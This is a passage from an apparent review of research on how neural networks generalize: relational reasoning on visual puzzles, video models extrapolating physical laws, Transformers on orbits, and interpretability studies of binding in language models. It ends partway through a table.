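With 15 training shapes, the ordinary Transformer was about as good as OCRA on three of the four puzzles. OCRA did better on those three only when the training set was cut to five shapes. This fits the theorem about template tasks, which says that error on new symbols falls as the training symbols become more varied. OCRA's relational design reduces the variety needed, but 15 shapes were already enough for the ordinary Transformer to apply most of these rules to 85 new ones.

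OCRA is expensive when a picture contains many objects. With 100 objects there are 4,950 pairs, and a Transformer that compares every pair vector with every other makes about 24.5 million comparisons. It also handled only puzzles with a single rule. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, combined slot attention with the Abstractor instead. The symbols start as the objects' position vectors, and each layer updates them:

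$$s_i^{(0)}=m_i,\qquad s_i^{(l)}=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,s_j^{(l-1)}W_v$$

The weights α_ij come from the feature vectors z alone. With 100 objects, a layer makes 10,000 comparisons, so the method can handle PGM. Its attention heads can follow several rules at once. For photographs, Mondal and colleagues replaced the small image encoder with DINO, a large pretrained vision Transformer.

### Shapes in an unfamiliar style

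ART's test characters are new but drawn in much the same style as the training ones. Puebla and Bowers changed the style as well. They trained models on thin outlines of irregular shapes, then tested them on the same rule with 13 other kinds of image, including filled shapes, thicker lines, arrows, rectangles and joined circles. The training sets had 28,000 images for match-to-sample and same-different, 98,000 for second-order same-different and 196,000 for relational match-to-sample.

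Puebla and Bowers compared six models that they classed as object-centric with a baseline ResNet-50, which was pretrained on photographs and has no mechanism for separating objects. The six were OCRA; slot attention with a simple network for comparing pairs; GAMR, which moves its attention around the picture and stores what it finds in a memory; a model that examines one glimpse at a time; a vision Transformer that passes its output back through itself; and a vision Transformer pretrained as part of CLIP. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 new kinds of image, where guessing scores 50%.

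| Model | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| OCRA | 83.4% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| GAMR | 81.2% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
| Slots with pair network | 81.7% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Glimpse model | 86.4% | 75.9% | 60.7% | 55.5% |
| Recurrent vision Transformer | 81.7% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
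| CLIP vision Transformer | 72.2% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |

All six object-centric models beat ResNet-50 on match-to-sample, but OCRA, which has a built-in relational bottleneck, was no better than ResNet-50 on the two hardest tests. Poor separation of objects doesn't seem to be the reason, because when Puebla and Bowers mapped which pixels influenced each answer, most of the models relied on the shapes and ignored the background.

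However, their averages combine failure to learn a task with failure to transfer it to new shapes. The two models that scored 50% on the hardest tests never learned the task with the training shapes either, and on relational match-to-sample four of the six never reached high accuracy on familiar shapes. Those scores are evidence that the task is hard to learn, but they provide little evidence about transfer. Same-different provides stronger evidence of poor transfer, because every model learned it almost perfectly on the original outlines but none averaged more than 80% correct in the new styles.

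Training on more kinds of image didn't solve the problem. Puebla and Bowers retrained ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP model on nine kinds of image and tested them on four others. GAMR and the CLIP model did well on match-to-sample, but the performance of all three models still dropped sharply on the other tests.

Puebla and Bowers may have lowered the scores by stopping training once a model reached 99% on familiar shapes. On COGS, a similar early stop had hidden much of a Transformer's ability to handle new combinations. Nobody has checked whether that happens here, but in the experiment with nine styles, the CLIP model reached 99% during its first pass through the data.

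### Comparing objects bit by bit

In November 2026 Say Eren and colleagues introduced a network that drops attention from the reasoning stage altogether. It uses the same pretrained slot attention as OCRA for the ART puzzles. Each slot contains 64 numbers, and comparing each number with five fixed thresholds turns the slot into 320 yes-or-no bits. A relation unit then looks at the same bit in two objects i and j:

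$$R_{ij}^{(b)}=U^{(b)}\big[B_i^{(b)},B_j^{(b)}\big]$$

Here B_i^(b) is bit b of object i, and U^(b) is a learned table with four entries, one for each combination of two bits. The network uses the same tables for every pair of objects. A table with a 1 for (0,0) and (1,1) and a 0 otherwise gives a 1 when the two bits match. With four such tables, two stars (1011 each) give 1111, and a star (1011) and a moon (1001) give 1101. Two copies of a new shape with the bits 0100 also give 1111. The later layers are also look-up tables, and the network scores each candidate answer by counting the 1s in the final layer's output.

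With five training shapes, this network scored 98.6% on same-different, over ten points more than OCRA, and 88.5% on relational match-to-sample. It scored one or two points below OCRA on the other two puzzles. Say Eren and colleagues then removed almost all the remaining training shapes.

| Puzzle | Training shapes | OCRA | Logic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 2 | 66.5% | 85.3% |
| Distribution of three | 4 | 65.6% | 72.1% |
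| Distribution of three, without reordered rows in training | 4 | 27.4% | 57.9% |

In the last row, OCRA scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The logic network also needed fewer training puzzles. On a test of identifying which of three panels contains a rotated shape, it scored 92.6% after 100 training examples, while OCRA scored 56.5% and the Slot Abstractor 34.8%, about the same as guessing. With 1,000 examples, all three scored above 90%.

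The advantage disappeared on matrix puzzles in a study by Say Eren and colleagues. They trained each model on 5,000 puzzles made of simple geometric shapes, then tested it on new puzzles with those shapes and on puzzles with card suits and stars. The table gives the score on familiar shapes and then on unseen ones.

| Rules in the puzzle | OCRA | Slot Abstractor | Logic network |
|---|---|---|---|
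| 1 | 98.3 / 87.5% | 99.5 / 92.3% | 94.4 / 83.8% |
| 2 | 88.5 / 79.1% | 92.1 / 80.0% | 84.7 / 75.9% |
| 3 | 84.8 / 76.9% | 88.3 / 78.3% | 80.3 / 70.4% |

Every model lost between 7 and 12 points on unseen shapes, and the logic network started from the lowest scores. Say Eren and colleagues suspect that it has difficulty combining rules about different properties because it compares only matching bits. Some of the loss on unseen shapes begins earlier, in the slots. A simple classifier that read a puzzle's bits could tell whether its rule concerned size or shade as well for unseen shapes as for familiar ones, but it detected rotation rules in 64.8% of cases with familiar shapes and 40.1% with unseen ones. The slot attention for this test had been trained only on the simple shapes, so its vectors may not reliably represent the angle of a spade or a star.

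### Relational structure or a fitted design

Some impressive results in this field come from shortcuts that the test images allowed. After training on a few icons, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, a predecessor of OCRA, could tell almost perfectly whether two unseen icons were the same or different. Puebla and Bowers found that it succeeded only when both shapes sat in the centre of their images, so that two "same" images were identical pixel for pixel. When they moved the shapes to random positions, the network couldn't learn the task at all. Inverting one pixel in one of two identical noise images dropped its confidence in "same" from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Training had not changed its image encoder, so the network was relying on the fact that even a random encoder gives identical images identical vectors.

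In the OCRA experiments, each shape was shifted at random by up to five pixels to guard against this shortcut. Other designs fit their tests in subtler ways. The logic network sorts objects from top to bottom and left to right before comparing them, which suits puzzles laid out in rows. Without the sorting, its score on the distribution-of-three task fell from 84.4% to 56.3%. The network also needs the number of objects to stay the same as in training.

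The design of the relational convolution network suits the card game Set just as closely. In Set, three cards form a "set" if each of four properties is either the same on all three or different on all three. The network had to judge whether five cards contained a set, and it was 97.9% accurate on sets it had never seen. The best of the other models, a graph network, reached 67.5%, even though the researchers ran 1,600 trials to tune the competing models. But the relational convolution network compared every group of three cards with the same templates and kept the strongest responses, which is close to the rules of the game. Its designers, like those of the epistemic graph network, built in a structure they already knew to be right.

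The Dual Attention Transformer is the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond the puzzles, because it also improved results on ordinary tasks. With 1.4 million parameters and two million training examples, it got 91.4% of the characters right when expanding polynomials, compared with 89.2% for a standard Transformer with 1.7 million parameters. On linear equations it scored 73.1% and the standard Transformer 53.2%, but a smaller, two-layer Transformer reached 64.0%, so part of the gap came from the larger Transformer training badly. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 89.7%, against 86.4% for a standard vision Transformer. The gains are modest, and none of the tests involved unseen objects.

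### What pretraining adds

A model pretrained on millions of varied images might already represent unfamiliar shapes well enough to compare them, without an architecture designed for relational reasoning. Tartaglini and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision Transformer pretrained as part of CLIP could learn the same-different task on one kind of shape and apply it to several others. They didn't test it on four of the 13 kinds of shape that Puebla and Bowers later used, and those four were among the hardest.

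The same type of model failed to reach high accuracy on seven of the 13, so pretraining hadn't given it a general notion of sameness. However, its average hardly fell as the tests became harder. It was the weakest of the six object-centric models on match-to-sample but the best on relational match-to-sample, at 70.7% against 62.5% for OCRA. It had no slots, and the pixels that influenced its answers were spread more widely over the picture than in the other models. Pretraining therefore helped more than OCRA's relational bottleneck on the hardest of these tests, although neither came close to solving it. CLIP dates from 2021, and the version tested is small by the standards of 2026, so the result doesn't show how well larger pretrained vision models would do.

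## Motion and collisions learned from simulated data

A physical law covers cases that nobody has observed. A ball with no force acting on it keeps its speed, so someone who learned this from balls moving at speeds of 1 to 4 can predict the motion of a ball moving at 6. A model that has learned only what its training videos look like has no basis for that prediction. Researchers can find out which a model has learned by generating data from a known law, so that they know the right answer in every case, and testing the model on sizes and speeds outside the training range. If the model can still perceive the objects but its error rises sharply outside that range, it hasn't learned the law in its general form.

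### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that many later studies build on, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They simulated three kinds of motion in two dimensions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. They then trained from scratch a set of diffusion Transformers, which turn random noise into a video step by step. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame video.

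| | Training range | OOD range |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Speed | 1 to 4 | 0 to 0.8, or 4.5 to 6 |

Some OOD tests changed only the radius or only the speed, and others changed both. A program located each ball in the generated frames, calculated its speed, and compared it with the simulator's:

$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

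Here N is the number of balls, T is the set of frames in which they are fully visible, and the two v's are the measured and true speeds. Even the simulator's own videos of steady motion had an error of 0.010 by this measure, because a program can't locate a ball perfectly from pixels.

On in-distribution tests, scaling up brought the error almost down to that floor. For steady motion, the error fell from 0.022 for a model with 22.5 million parameters and 30,000 training videos to 0.012 for one with 310 million parameters and 3 million videos. On out-of-distribution tests, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. A medium-sized model scored 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, with no clear trend. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. Compressing and restoring the true videos raised the error only from 0.0099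 to 0.0105, so the network that compresses the videos for the Transformer wasn't the cause.

The models could fill small gaps in the speeds they were trained on, but not wide ones. When the training speeds were 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the model tended to predict that a ball starting at a speed in between would speed up or slow down towards one of the two ranges. With a narrower gap, it got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it handled unseen pairs of speeds if training pairs surrounded them, but made large errors on pairs beyond the edge of the training data.

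### New combinations of objects

Kang and colleagues tested new combinations with a different simulator, in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object. They kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Parameters | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
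|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

Even the set of six combinations included every pair of object types, so the models had seen each pair interact. The improvement is large, but the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the largest training set was ten times the size of the smallest. The judges also rated plausibility rather than accuracy. A ball that narrowly misses a gap can look as natural as one that falls through, and the researchers found such cases when the ball and the gap differed in size by about a pixel.

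The models could also combine events that appeared separately in training. One was trained on videos of a blue square moving past a still red ball, and of a red ball bouncing off a wall beside a still blue square. When both objects moved at once, it predicted both motions correctly. But when no training video showed a red ball bouncing, the red ball sometimes vanished from the predicted video after a collision.

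### Copying the nearest training video

Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example when tested outside the training range. Their main evidence comes from balls that moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4 in training and 1 to 2.5 in the test. A model trained on balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirror images of those videos, so that some balls moved left, the model sometimes made a slow ball turn around and go left, although no ball reversed direction in training.

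To find out what the models treated as similar, the researchers trained them on data in which two properties always occurred together. One model saw only red balls and blue squares. Given three frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, and it turned red squares into balls, without exception in 1,400 tests. Similar tests of other pairs of properties showed that the models preserved colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. The order stayed the same with a different compression network.

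The likely reason is that changing a ball's colour alters all of its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only a few pixels near the corners. In a test with balls and rings, where a change of shape affects many more pixels, the model no longer always kept the colour.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that the model did not learn a law, because colour predicted shape perfectly in training, as it did with the red cubes and blue spheres. The slow balls that sped up are better evidence, because the first three frames showed their speed and that speed was not tied to any other property in training.

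### A lamp in an earthquake

A study from November 2026 found behaviour that copying doesn't easily explain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six pretrained video models to scenes in which an earthquake shakes a ceiling and a lamp swings from it. Each model received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling, and generated 12 seconds of video. The 5,206 training videos followed the equation

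$$\ddot\theta=-\omega_n^2\sin\theta-\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta-2\zeta\omega_n\dot\theta$$

where θ is the lamp's angle, u the position of the ceiling, L the lamp's effective length, ζ the damping, and ω_n sets the lamp's natural period. Nothing in the training objective mentioned the equation. It only compared generated videos with true ones, in compressed form.

The researchers tested three consequences of the equation, each harder to detect than the last. The lamp should swing most when the shaking matches its natural period. It should stay on a circle, so it rises at both ends of its swing. And a wide swing should take slightly longer than a narrow one:

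$$T(\theta_0)=T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right)$$

At 60 degrees, θ₀ is 1.05 radians, so the swing takes about 7% longer than a very small one. All six models reproduced the first effect, and five reproduced all three, although the third accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in training.

The five models reproduced the third effect reliably only when they were given two seconds of earlier motion. Given a single frame of a lamp held at 45 or 60 degrees, only Alibaba's Wan reproduced it, in three of four runs. Tencent's Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees. A single frame shows the lamp's position but not its speed, and every training lamp had started at rest. So a model can follow a law once motion is under way and still fail to start the motion correctly.

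Wan also handled lengths outside its training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. With lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lengths calculated from the periods of its generated swings had a median error of at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away, so copying the nearest case would have given a much larger error.

Pretraining seems to matter here. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same videos, one of them a small version of Wan. On ordinary validation cases, these models' error was 0.46 to 0.56 times that of the pretrained Wan, and with two seconds of earlier motion they also reproduced the longer period of wide swings. But from a single frame at 45 or 60 degrees, neither kept the lamp's shape. They extrapolated the period correctly to new lengths in 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while the pretrained Wan did so in all 36. When a scene contained three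 lamps, both models merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp was in every training video, while all six pretrained models kept all three.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the large Wan also had frozen weights, and the small one matched only the number of parameters that the researchers adjusted. Nobody knows how many swinging objects the pretrained models had seen, though none could produce a normal swing before the extra training. Pretraining doesn't always help. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained model, on steadily moving balls, its OOD error was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. Its in-distribution error was also higher. They attribute this to the difference between internet videos and videos of plain coloured balls.

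Collisions remained difficult. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained one version of Wan on a rocking block as well, the block lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost when it hit the floor. Compressing and restoring the true videos preserved the full loss of speed, so the error arose in the generating model. *The Latent Clock* (2026) finds that in other systems the compression itself distorts the speed of a ball's rebound, because a collision takes up only a few frames and the decoder averages over the moments when it might have happened. The paper's remedy is to penalise errors in the ball's movement just before and after impact while training the compression network.

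### Orbits without pixels

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions over time rather than as images. The model learned to predict the next positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

That in-distribution test doesn't show whether the model had learned Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the model extrapolates when it learns a new task from a few examples, a method they call an inductive bias probe.

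In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. These quantities are the system's state. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each of which labelled 100 points on orbits with a different simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and gave all the copies the same new orbits. If the copies rely on the state, two orbits in similar states should get similar answers from each copy, whatever function that copy had learned. For two inputs x_i and x_j, the measure is

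$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right]$$

where m̂_D is the copy trained on data set D. If three copies answer 1, 4 and 2 for one orbit and 1, 3 and 2 for another, the squared differences are 0, 1 and 0, so the measure is −1/3. Vafa and colleagues compared these values with those of a simple reference model that receives the true state. The two agreed poorly. The Transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

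They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Given the reference model's predictions, the program found Newton's law every time.

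The orbits don't fully determine the forces the model is tested on. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass, so the positions don't reveal m₁m₂. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the model two true force values for each test orbit, which determine the masses' contribution, so the model only has to account for distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the implied force law was still wrong.

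Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so two neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than two distant ones. After training, the vectors still reflected the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Entering coordinates as ordinary numbers gave better predictions, provided the researchers added noise to the inputs during training so that the model learned to correct small errors.

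Even then, the model fitted ellipses. With 100 earlier positions in view, its internal vectors encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu, Sanborn and colleagues let it see only two positions at a time, the R² for force rose to 0.999. The mathematics of motion makes this unsurprising. Over a short time step Δt,

$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}+a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

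where r is the position and a the acceleration. A model that sees two positions already has the first two terms, and to be accurate it has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a long history it can continue the curve instead, and this was also more accurate, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. So a Transformer can represent Newton's force, but training it to predict positions doesn't make it do so if another method predicts them better. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force-based version to cope better with unfamiliar orbits, but they did not test this.

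### Pixels or Transformers

The orbit experiments show that Transformers can fail to learn a law even when they don't have to interpret images. Models that aren't Transformers can fail too. Stable Video Diffusion, which had the high OOD error on moving balls, is mainly a convolutional network with added attention layers. Vafa and colleagues compared several architectures on two other problems, but not on orbits. In the first, a token moved along a line of five positions, and recurrent networks were better than the Transformer at treating sequences that ended in the same position alike. In the second, the board game Othello, every architecture did poorly at this.

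The closest comparison uses Kang and colleagues' simulator. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built a small video model called LDR, which also learns only from pixels. A convolutional network reduces each frame to a list of coordinates, recording the centre and spread of each feature it detects. LDR calculates velocities and accelerations from the first three frames and then repeats three steps:

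$$a_{\text{new}}=a+f(v,s),\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v+a_{\text{new}},\qquad s_{\text{new}}=s+v_{\text{new}}$$

Here s, v and a are the position, velocity and acceleration of the coordinates, and f, a small fully connected network, is the only learned part of these steps. If a ball is at 10, 15 and 20 in the first three frames, its velocity is 5 and its acceleration 0. If f outputs zero, the next position is 25. The same calculation works at any speed, including speeds that never occurred in training.

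The table gives the average error in position over five tasks, including collisions and bouncing balls.

| Model | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Transformer | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| LDR | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| LDR without the built-in velocity and acceleration steps | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| LDR with dense features instead of coordinates | 0.062 | 0.151 |

LDR's error barely rose outside the training range, so pixels contain enough information to extrapolate from. The version without the built-in steps predicted motion without a Transformer, but its error still more than doubled. On bouncing balls, its OOD error was 0.439, worse than the Transformer's 0.243. An inductive bias towards steady motion helped most, but it amounts to building in part of the law that the experiment was meant to test. LDR gained least on collisions, where velocity changes abruptly, but it still beat the Transformer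 there. The graph network that Vafa and colleagues cite as having recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits also had Newton's laws of motion built in.

Coordinates worked better than dense features, which supports the idea behind object-centric prediction of forecasting how objects move instead of forecasting whole images. But LDR's coordinates aren't slots, because nothing assigns each feature to one object, and a single feature could respond to two balls at once. None of the four models compared was a Transformer that predicts from coordinates or slots, so the experiment can't show how much of the diffusion Transformer's error comes from attention and how much from its dense representation of the video.

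Other researchers keep the Transformer and change its training. In *PHANTOM*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) blame the usual objective of predicting frames, and they train an addition to Wan that also predicts features linked to physical behaviour. This raised scores on tests such as Physics-IQ, but those tests don't control what the model has already seen. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) is closer to Kang and colleagues' design. It trains video models with a reward for Newtonian motion and tests them on throws and ramps outside the training range, such as slopes of 45 to 60 degrees after training on 15 to 45.

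## What the inside of trained models shows

Two models can give the same answers in different ways, just as fitted ellipses and Newton's law can both predict orbits. Researchers therefore also study a trained model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. This sometimes lets them identify the step where the model goes wrong.

### Reading activations and changing them

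The simpler method is probing. A researcher records the activations at one layer for many inputs and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as an object's colour. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the model may not use it.

To find out whether it does, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. This is usually called patching.

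Probing a model and intervening on it can give different results. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) studied a vision Transformer that saw two pairs of shapes and had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation. From about the fifth layer onwards, a probe could read almost perfectly whether each pair was "same" or "different". But adding a vector that stands for "different" to the model's representation of a "same" pair changed its answer reliably only at the fifth layer. In later layers the probe could still read the judgement, but the model no longer relied on it.

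### Markers that tie a person to a country

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses interventions to study binding in a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. One of its texts said that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name Bob's city, which requires some record that Thailand goes with Bob.

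Their hypothesis is that the model adds a marker to both members of a pair. If e is the person, a the country and k the number of the pair, the activations at the two words are

$$Z_E=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad Z_A=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

The f vectors represent the person and the country. The b vectors, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding ID vectors, represent only which person and country belong together. To answer the question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding ID vector matches his.

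Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' markers by averaging activations over 500 texts, which cancelled out the effect of the particular countries. Adding this difference to France's activations and subtracting it from Thailand's swaps the markers. Alice's marker hasn't changed, so the model should now place her in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

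| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' markers | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's markers | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change the countries by random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Position in the text mattered much less. When the researchers made the model treat the two people's names as if their positions were swapped, its answers hardly changed.

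Markers taken from one task also worked in another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the researchers replaced the markers with ones from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 80% with markers from texts about favourite foods and 71% with markers from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with markers from the same kind of text and 31% with random vectors. The interventions worked better in larger models.

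### Roles that don't depend on the word

Binding also matters when a model has to infer a rule. Given "cat moon cat", "lamp river lamp" and "stone cloud", the next word should be "stone", because the pattern is ABA. If the pattern were ABB, it would be "cloud". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on problems like this made of random words. The model got 95% right, and the paper traces the computation through three groups of attention heads.

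In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. The second "cat" attends to the first, and the heads output mainly the position of the match, so their output represents the role A and depends little on the word itself. The Abstractor does something close to this by design. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend to the last word of each example and predict that the next role is also A. In later layers, retrieval heads find "stone", the word that fills role A in the unfinished example.

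The main test used pairs of prompts such as "cat moon cat" and "moon cat cat". Both end in "cat", but that word has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the early heads' output at that word from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. Since the word was the same, the output must have carried its role. Switching off the most influential heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off less influential heads had the same effect only when nearly all the heads were off.

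The patching used only problems that Llama had answered correctly, so it explains the model's successes but not its errors. The roles also weren't fully abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why a language model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter.

A different model can solve the same task differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks the size of GPT-2 from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two types. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the activations and rotated them depending on the rule, so that later layers read out the right one.

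Li and Webb then tested what makes a model represent roles. They replaced the average activation for one rule with the average for the other and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate.

| What they varied | Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
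| Number of symbols | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of symbols that always fill the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The comparison of rules is confounded by pattern length, because the ten rules had patterns of five symbols and the two rules had patterns of three. The last row is the clearest case of a shortcut. If every symbol always has the same role, a model can score near the maximum on ordinary tests by learning each symbol's role and ignoring the pattern. When Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, models trained this way on 100 symbols failed, but models trained on 10,000 symbols passed, however strongly symbols were tied to roles in training.

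A fully connected network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the Transformer. This suggests that variety in the data matters more than attention for this kind of task. The result doesn't contradict the proof that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols, because the test problems recombined symbols from training. Li and Webb don't know how the fully connected network represents the roles.

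### Learning to follow a chain of variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) observed a binding mechanism form during training. They trained a Transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. A program might include the assignments b = 8, q = b and z = q, and end with a query for z. The answer, 8, is found by tracing back three steps. These chains of assignments had up to four steps, and every program also contained irrelevant chains.

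| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Gave some digit, almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Followed the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. To trace the final method, the researchers changed the starting number and patched activations from the changed program into the original, one place at a time. In the example, the number moves from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and from there to the question. Each step happens about one layer later than the last. One attention head took part in two different steps, so the model partly reuses its components.

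The trained model kept the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, its earliest layers still copied that number directly to the end of the program. The general method overrode the shortcut only when it would have given the wrong answer.

The account has gaps. In programs with four steps, the patched number could not be traced after the second step, although the model still answered almost perfectly. All the test programs also had the same length and maximum number of steps as the training programs. Because each step needs later layers than the one before, the model's method would probably fail on much longer chains.

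### A shortcut that breaks at the fifth step

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) reports that BERT failed on chains only slightly longer than those it was trained on. Each problem is a shuffled list of clauses, and each clause either keeps or flips the value of the previous variable in the chain. For example, if a is up, b flips a and c flips b, then c is up.

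After training on chains of four, BERT was perfect on the fourth variable but scored about 50%, close to guessing, on the fifth and sixth. ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, generalised to the longer chains.

Redman and colleagues then looked at small versions of both models with one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each clause attended mostly to the clause before it, as it would need to if the model were working through the chain. In the later layers of BERT, every clause attended to the same single token in the first clause, which they identify as the shortcut. They didn't patch any activations, though, so they haven't shown what BERT computed from that token or that this attention pattern caused the failure.

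The study mainly tested whether a model can build on what it has learned. The researchers trained both models on a second and third set of problems with the same structure but a different kind of flip. ALBERT learned each new set faster. BERT benefited less, and one of its four runs never learned the new sets. Both forgot the earlier sets almost completely, but mixing in 1% of the old examples prevented this.

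Neither model could then combine the flips properly. On chains that mixed all three kinds, the small ALBERT got about 35% of fifth variables right, or nearly 60% when its training included old examples. Training on the mixed chains from the start gave 85%. Training that gradually joined new flips to old ones raised ALBERT to about the same level, but not BERT, which had already learned its shortcut.

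Wu and colleagues' model learned a shortcut early in training but still developed the general method, probably because of its training data. The shortcut, copying the number on the first line, gave wrong answers on many training programs, so training kept correcting it, whereas BERT's shortcut was right on every chain of four.

### Seeing shapes, then comparing them

Some vision Transformers divide relational tasks into stages. Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on two tasks. One was to judge whether two objects had the same colour and shape, and the other was relational match-to-sample with two pairs of objects. The CLIP and DINOv2 models scored at least 97% on both.

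In the CLIP model's first few layers, patches attended mainly to other patches of the same object. Around the fifth or sixth layer, their attention shifted to the other object in the pair and then, in the harder task, to the other pair. During the early stage, the model stored colour and shape separately, so the researchers could give an object another object's colour without disturbing its shape. Other models, including one trained from scratch, showed no clear stages.

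To test how abstract the comparison was, they replaced the vectors for colour or shape in both objects with invented ones. The model usually still judged correctly whether the objects matched if the invented vector was the sum of two familiar ones, but it failed completely with random vectors. This may be why the CLIP model that Puebla and Bowers tested did worse on shapes drawn in new styles. If a new style produces vectors very different from the familiar ones, a comparison that works only near familiar vectors will fail.

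The strongest evidence that both stages matter comes from adding them to models that lacked them. Lepori and colleagues trained models from scratch on only some combinations of colour and shape. They added an objective that rewarded keeping colour and shape separate, one that rewarded attending within objects before attending between them, or both.

| Extra objective | Same-different, new images | Same-different, new combinations | Match-to-sample, new images | Match-to-sample, new combinations |
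|---|---|---|---|---|
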